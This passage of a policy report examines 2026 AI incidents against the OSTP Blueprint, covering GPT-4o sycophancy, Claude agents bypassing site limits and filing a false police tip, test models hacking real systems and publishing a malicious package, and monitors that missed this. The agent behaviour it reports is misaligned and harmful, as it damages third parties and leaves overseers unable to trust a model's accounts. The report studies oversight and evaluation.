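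- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched. It later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began.

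OpenAI's rollback was a successful example of the Blueprint's fallback. The company had a working version ready, and someone senior enough to order its return did so within days. OpenAI could do this because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back. The rollback still came too late for anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

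The failure before launch resembles the example of the drifting sepsis predictor, in which nurses see better alerts and conclude that the system has improved. OpenAI saw satisfied users and concluded the same. In both cases, users were not judging whether the system served them well. OpenAI also ran the human-led checks that OSTP recommended, and testers noticed a sign of the problem. But OSTP did not say what to do when a tester's impression contradicts good metrics.

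OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it keeps a promise to act on impressions. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It concluded that no launch is "small", which is a reasonable lesson for a product with so many users.

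### Claude on real websites

People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because so many were using the model, but an AI agent working alone may make a mistake that nobody sees.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior that the company had found:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
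- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token (a digital key) or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but it did not name the organizations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Most were examples of what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

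The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on the police's site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

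That was 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, states that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. So at most about three weeks of the delay came after the company knew, and the rest was a failure of detection. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that police complained they had heard nothing for months.

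The tip did little harm because it happened to be labeled as spam. A more convincing tip could have taken up a detective's time or upset a victim's family. The police said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so the Blueprint's monitoring recommendations would have applied to it. OSTP would probably have expected someone to compare, soon after the run, what the model did on those pages with what it was supposed to do. But Anthropic was the user, so no customer was in a position to complain, and the people affected had no reason to think of an AI company when they saw an odd form.

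Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behavior less likely. It also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

### Harm during testing

Anthropic considered the October cases much less serious than four others that happened during its pre-release testing. It gave the first public account on July 30, saying that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an exercise connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In each exercise, the model was told that it had no internet access and had to break into a fictional target to retrieve a piece of secret data.

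Anthropic published a fuller assessment on September 9. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

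Anthropic had records of all this but took months to find some of it. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January 2026, but staff found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them and found no other case as serious. At this scale, people can only spot-check, and the same kind of system that is under investigation has to do most of the monitoring.

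The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could reach was simulated. By September it thought the models' reasoning on this point was biased toward finishing the task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

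This matters because some monitors read a model's reasoning. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that reviewed written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that nothing was real, which led the monitor to treat the run as harmless. OSTP's advice to check what happened, and not just an operator's opinion of it, also applies to a model's account of its own actions.

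These incidents may not generalize far, because the models were running without the cyber safeguards that protect released versions and had been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and says Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth. Even so, Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe.

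### Where the Blueprint's sequence breaks down

OSTP expected developers to consult, test and reduce risks before deployment, then to monitor "for the lifespan of the deployed automated system". This order suits a hospital's predictive system, which cannot harm a patient until the hospital turns it on, so the developer can safely find faults during testing.

Testing a frontier model can cause harm, and companies use these models for their own work before releasing them to customers. A model that can act on the internet can affect the public before its release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

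UK AISI had learned this partly from its own cybersecurity exercise, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after reassessing how it designs evaluations, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of evaluations as they run. Evaluations now need the kind of monitoring that OSTP asked for after deployment.

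Developers could apply much of the Blueprint's advice during training, including continuous measurement, manual checks and giving a senior person the power to stop the system. A fallback is harder to apply at that stage, because restoring last month's version of a model does not recover leaked data or remove a malicious package from someone else's computer. A developer would need to contain the model beforehand.

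OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes furthest in this direction. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because models develop new, hard-to-predict behavior as they become more capable. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. A developer following them would have to justify continuing to train a model, whereas OSTP expected a decision about whether to deploy it.

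Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It also paused some training, moved teams to other work, and required each team to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies have slowed some releases or given models to selected partners first, but neither is stopping. They prefer the term "pacing" and have signed a joint letter on the subject.

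These measures are mostly voluntary, apart from duties such as the incident reports that California's SB 53 requires. UK AISI said it did not want to mandate requirements for developers, and hoped instead to help the industry agree on best practice that could later become formal standards. British legislators were less patient, and in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in AI regulation, including the lack of enforceable containment, a power to stop, and controls on training and internal deployment.

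## Independent evaluation and the publication of results

Much of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Anthropic searched its own transcripts, judged how serious each case was and decided what to publish. Under the first principle of OSTP's Blueprint, independent evaluators should instead confirm that a system is safe and effective, and their results should be public "whenever possible". Outsiders gained much more access to frontier developers in the autumn of 2026, but nearly all of it depends on the developers' consent, and the public sees only part of what the evaluators find.

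### The Blueprint's conditions as a checklist

OSTP wanted developers to design systems so that outsiders could test them, for example through an application programming interface, which lets an outside program send requests to a system and record its answers. It also wanted evaluators to get samples of the associated data. Its examples of evaluators include third-party auditors and also journalists, whom a company would rarely invite. OSTP set other conditions on when evaluators get access, how complete that access is, and how they are protected against losing it.

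OSTP said that evaluators' access had to be consistent with privacy, security and the law, including intellectual property law. It did not say who would choose or pay the evaluators, or who would verify a developer's reasons for ending their access.

The Michigan study of the sepsis predictor avoided most of these difficulties because the researchers' own hospitals ran the model and kept the records. Outsiders can test a released chatbot almost as freely, but they need the developer's permission to try an unreleased model, switch off its safeguards or read the company's internal data. The table applies OSTP's conditions to three arrangements for that kind of access.

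| Blueprint condition | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | Government testers | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | A nonprofit that Anthropic invited |
| Timely access to the deployment-ready version | Before and after the release of major new models | Up to 30 days before the first trusted partners get a model | Eleven weeks of access to the company, not tied to one release |
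| Genuine, unfiltered access to the full system | In part: testers had little time in 2024, and their version of o1 struggled with tools | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished | Close to what the company's own risk staff have |
| No revocation without verified justification | Not met: voluntary | Not met: voluntary | Not met: Anthropic can end it |
| Results public whenever possible | Detailed reports in 2024, but no duty to publish | Classified benchmark, and no published plan for reporting results | Main conclusions public, most of the key evidence redacted |

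### CAISI's agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with NIST, the parent body of CAISI, that let government testers "receive access to major new models" before and after public release. This timing matches what the Blueprint asks for. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

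The testers could still publish if they and the companies wanted to, and in late 2024 they published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The reports covered jailbreaks that worked on the Claude model, which a company that insisted on secrecy would probably not have allowed. But publication depends on goodwill, so it can stop without anyone breaking a rule.

The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 showed why publishing evaluation results matters. CAISI's favorable opinion of the safeguards was important evidence about whether the order made sense, but the public heard it only from Anthropic. A published assessment would have let readers check whether Anthropic had described that opinion fairly.

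CAISI has no commercial stake in the models it tests, so it is more independent of developers than a paid auditor is. It is less independent of the government. OSTP's list of evaluators included inspectors general, who are also officials, but Congress gave them legal protections so they could criticize their own agencies. CAISI's staff have no comparable protection if they disagree with the commerce secretary.

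### The framework of August 2026

Executive Order 14409 is narrower than the CAISI agreements, covering only a model's ability in cyber operations. The order required the NSA and several other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for identifying "covered frontier models". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

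The order set an August 1 deadline for the framework. On August 3 a White House official said the administration had finalized it, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no immediate details about the metrics or how the government would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration also did not disclose when companies would start using the framework. Four months later the text is still secret, although the advocates requested its release.

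Under the 2026 framework, both the rules and the results are secret. Companies also filed their red-team reports under Biden's Executive Order 14110 in confidence, but the Commerce Department published the proposed rule for those reports and invited comments, so anyone could read and object to what companies would have to report.

The 30-day window gives the government a chance to find problems before even the first outside customers get the model. Officials may also get more than a query interface. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and the answers would come close to OSTP's "full system". It is unknown whether officials ask these questions. The government also may not see the version that customers will get, because a developer can change a model or its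 safeguards in the final weeks.

The order's focus on hacking leaves out much of what the Blueprint covers. A model that was mediocre at cyberattacks would not become a covered model by being unusually helpful with pathogens. The order also does not address whether a model works well for the people who rely on it. The Congressional Research Service describes this as part of a shift from the safety of AI systems, the main concern of Biden's order, toward protecting systems and infrastructure from attack.

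### METR inside Anthropic

The fullest outside access to a frontier developer so far comes from a private arrangement. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On October 15 the company announced that a team from METR had started work on these terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

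Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive information in categories the two defined beforehand, but Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

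Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, officials who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners home and Anthropic can send home its evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, and METR is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

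The objection about revocation is right, and the Blueprint itself sets that condition. The objection about closeness is harder to judge because few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them know each other from earlier jobs. Money is less of a problem. METR is funded by donations, and in August it reported new commitments of around $71 million over six months.

METR's record also counts in its favor. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from automated research was low and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and their lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Two months earlier, a METR employee had spent three weeks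 attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded to a year of such criticism by widening METR's access, but a company with more to hide might respond differently.

Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government guaranteed the access, the company could no longer withdraw it at will, and the evaluators would be much more like bank examiners.

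### The November assessment and its redactions

METR's first large piece of work using this access appeared on November 5. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than testing a model before its release. The question bears on one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details and summarizes the results.

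METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

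So the evidence points to a figure close to the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. A reader would need to see the most important evidence to judge whether Anthropic had crossed it, but the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have read it differently. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

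METR had negotiated a right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers usually learn less than this about redactions, though METR found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it. The problem had scarcely arisen earlier in the year with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies made no redactions important to that report's conclusions beyond those it noted. The November work examined in more depth how one company does its research, and the conflict between access and publication grew.

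Through this access, the public still learned something it could not have learned otherwise. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the gain at less than double. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Each statement in the public report was defensible, but the report as a whole left readers more confident than the company was.

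METR also evaluates particular models before release, which is closer to what OSTP intended. METR's *Updates* lists summaries of such evaluations for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The first appeared on the day OpenAI released the model to a small group of customers, so readers had an outside opinion before the wider release.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who are willing to explain the data. In the fall of 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of what employees risk by doing so.

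OpenAI asked METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

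OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company gave no specifics publicly. It described to Fortune a pattern of misconduct that included multiple violations, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

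The three disagree, and their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
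- Balesni said he believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and the group's letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

In a letter published on October 8, the dismissed researchers denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they urged the company to keep its promise to let in third-party safety monitors.

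Outsiders cannot determine who is right. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be honest, if managers thought he had given METR something he was not authorized to share and he thought that sharing it was his assignment. An employer has good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in detail, but without those details other employees cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the cautious ones will say less.

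Under the Blueprint, a developer needs a verified justification to cut off an evaluator but not to remove the evaluator's main contact, a problem OSTP did not foresee. So far OpenAI has not ended its relationship with METR. On October 22 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Some or all of that work may have predated the dismissals, so it is weak evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff talk to METR now.

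### What California requires developers to disclose

Most of the disclosures described so far were voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, made some of them a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these large developers to:

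- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change to it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, which summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury
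- send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally

A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

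SB 53 comes closer to the Blueprint on reporting than on evaluation. A company must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. Incident reports go to the state, not the public, and the state's first annual anonymized summary is not due until 2027.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophe, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether it counts probably depends on the deception clause, and a company's lawyers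 could argue that it does not count.

A year after the law passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice, called it "a critical first step". Under the law, as the report explains it, companies are trusted to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. The report concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. Basic choices remain open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may have the same gaps. One of the report's thirteen writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services,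 and another has joined Anthropic.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A company may not retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the protection would not clearly extend to someone in Korbak's position.

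### The auditors due by December 31

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies have until December 31, 2026, to hire external auditors to monitor model safety.

An auditor usually checks whether an organization follows a set of rules, while an evaluator such as METR investigates an open question. The Accord does not strictly distinguish the two. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and it announced METR's access at the same time, so it may believe it has already complied. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the auditors, so an auditor who starts work in December will have no common standard to audit against and will probably have to rely on the company's own framework. There is no deadline for publishing the results.

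If six companies used six auditors with no shared method, their results would also be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, raised this problem in October, according to EconoTimes. She said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system as well as access, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. An evaluator of AI agents should also examine the software around the model, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. Access to "the full system" would therefore include that software as well as the model.

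### How much should stay secret

Secrecy is easier to justify for frontier models than for most of the systems OSTP had in mind. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon, or of which jailbreak defeated its safeguards, could serve as instructions. A published benchmark loses its value once its questions enter a model's training data, and a developer who knows exactly where a cyber threshold lies could train a model to score just below it. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest levels staff refer to unreleased models only by code names. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding model details and cyber-threat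 data could also attract attackers.

The case for redacting trade secrets is more mixed. Anthropic justified its November redactions by saying that the information could speed up other developers. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, as the company argues, publishing methods for faster research would increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered, and under the agreement the company decides what to remove.

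OSTP accepted that intellectual property and national security could limit publication, but it still wanted oversight bodies to see the withheld information. METR filled part of that role at Anthropic, where its staff saw evidence unavailable to readers. However, METR has no public mandate and no duty to share the evidence with a body that has one.

The 2026 government framework has no known provision for independent evaluation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Without outside validation, nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to the most capable models, so applicants cannot tell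 whether they qualify and the public cannot judge whether the choices are fair.

Liu would keep the benchmark classified but have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to check it as third-party assessors. These laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the program for approving cloud services. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu admits that another layer of review would take time and money, which matters when the whole window is 30 days.

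The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors under the proposal, so they would be independent of the companies but not of the government. They could catch a badly designed test, but they would be less likely to object if officials used a sound test to punish a company the officials disliked, as some suspected had happened when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Published criteria would protect better against this kind of misuse, since a company could cite them.

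The security arguments do not justify hiding the rules themselves. The government could publish who must take part, what happens after a bad result, how a company can appeal and how often it has used the process, without revealing any test questions. The security arguments also do not apply to the ordinary systems that the Blueprint mostly concerns. Nobody can build a weapon from a formula for scoring defendants, for example, and a person's freedom may depend on finding an error in it. OSTP cited Idaho's law on pretrial risk assessments, which opens all the documents and data used to build such a tool to public inspection and bars anyone from using a trade secret claim to withhold that information from a defendant who seeks it in a criminal case.
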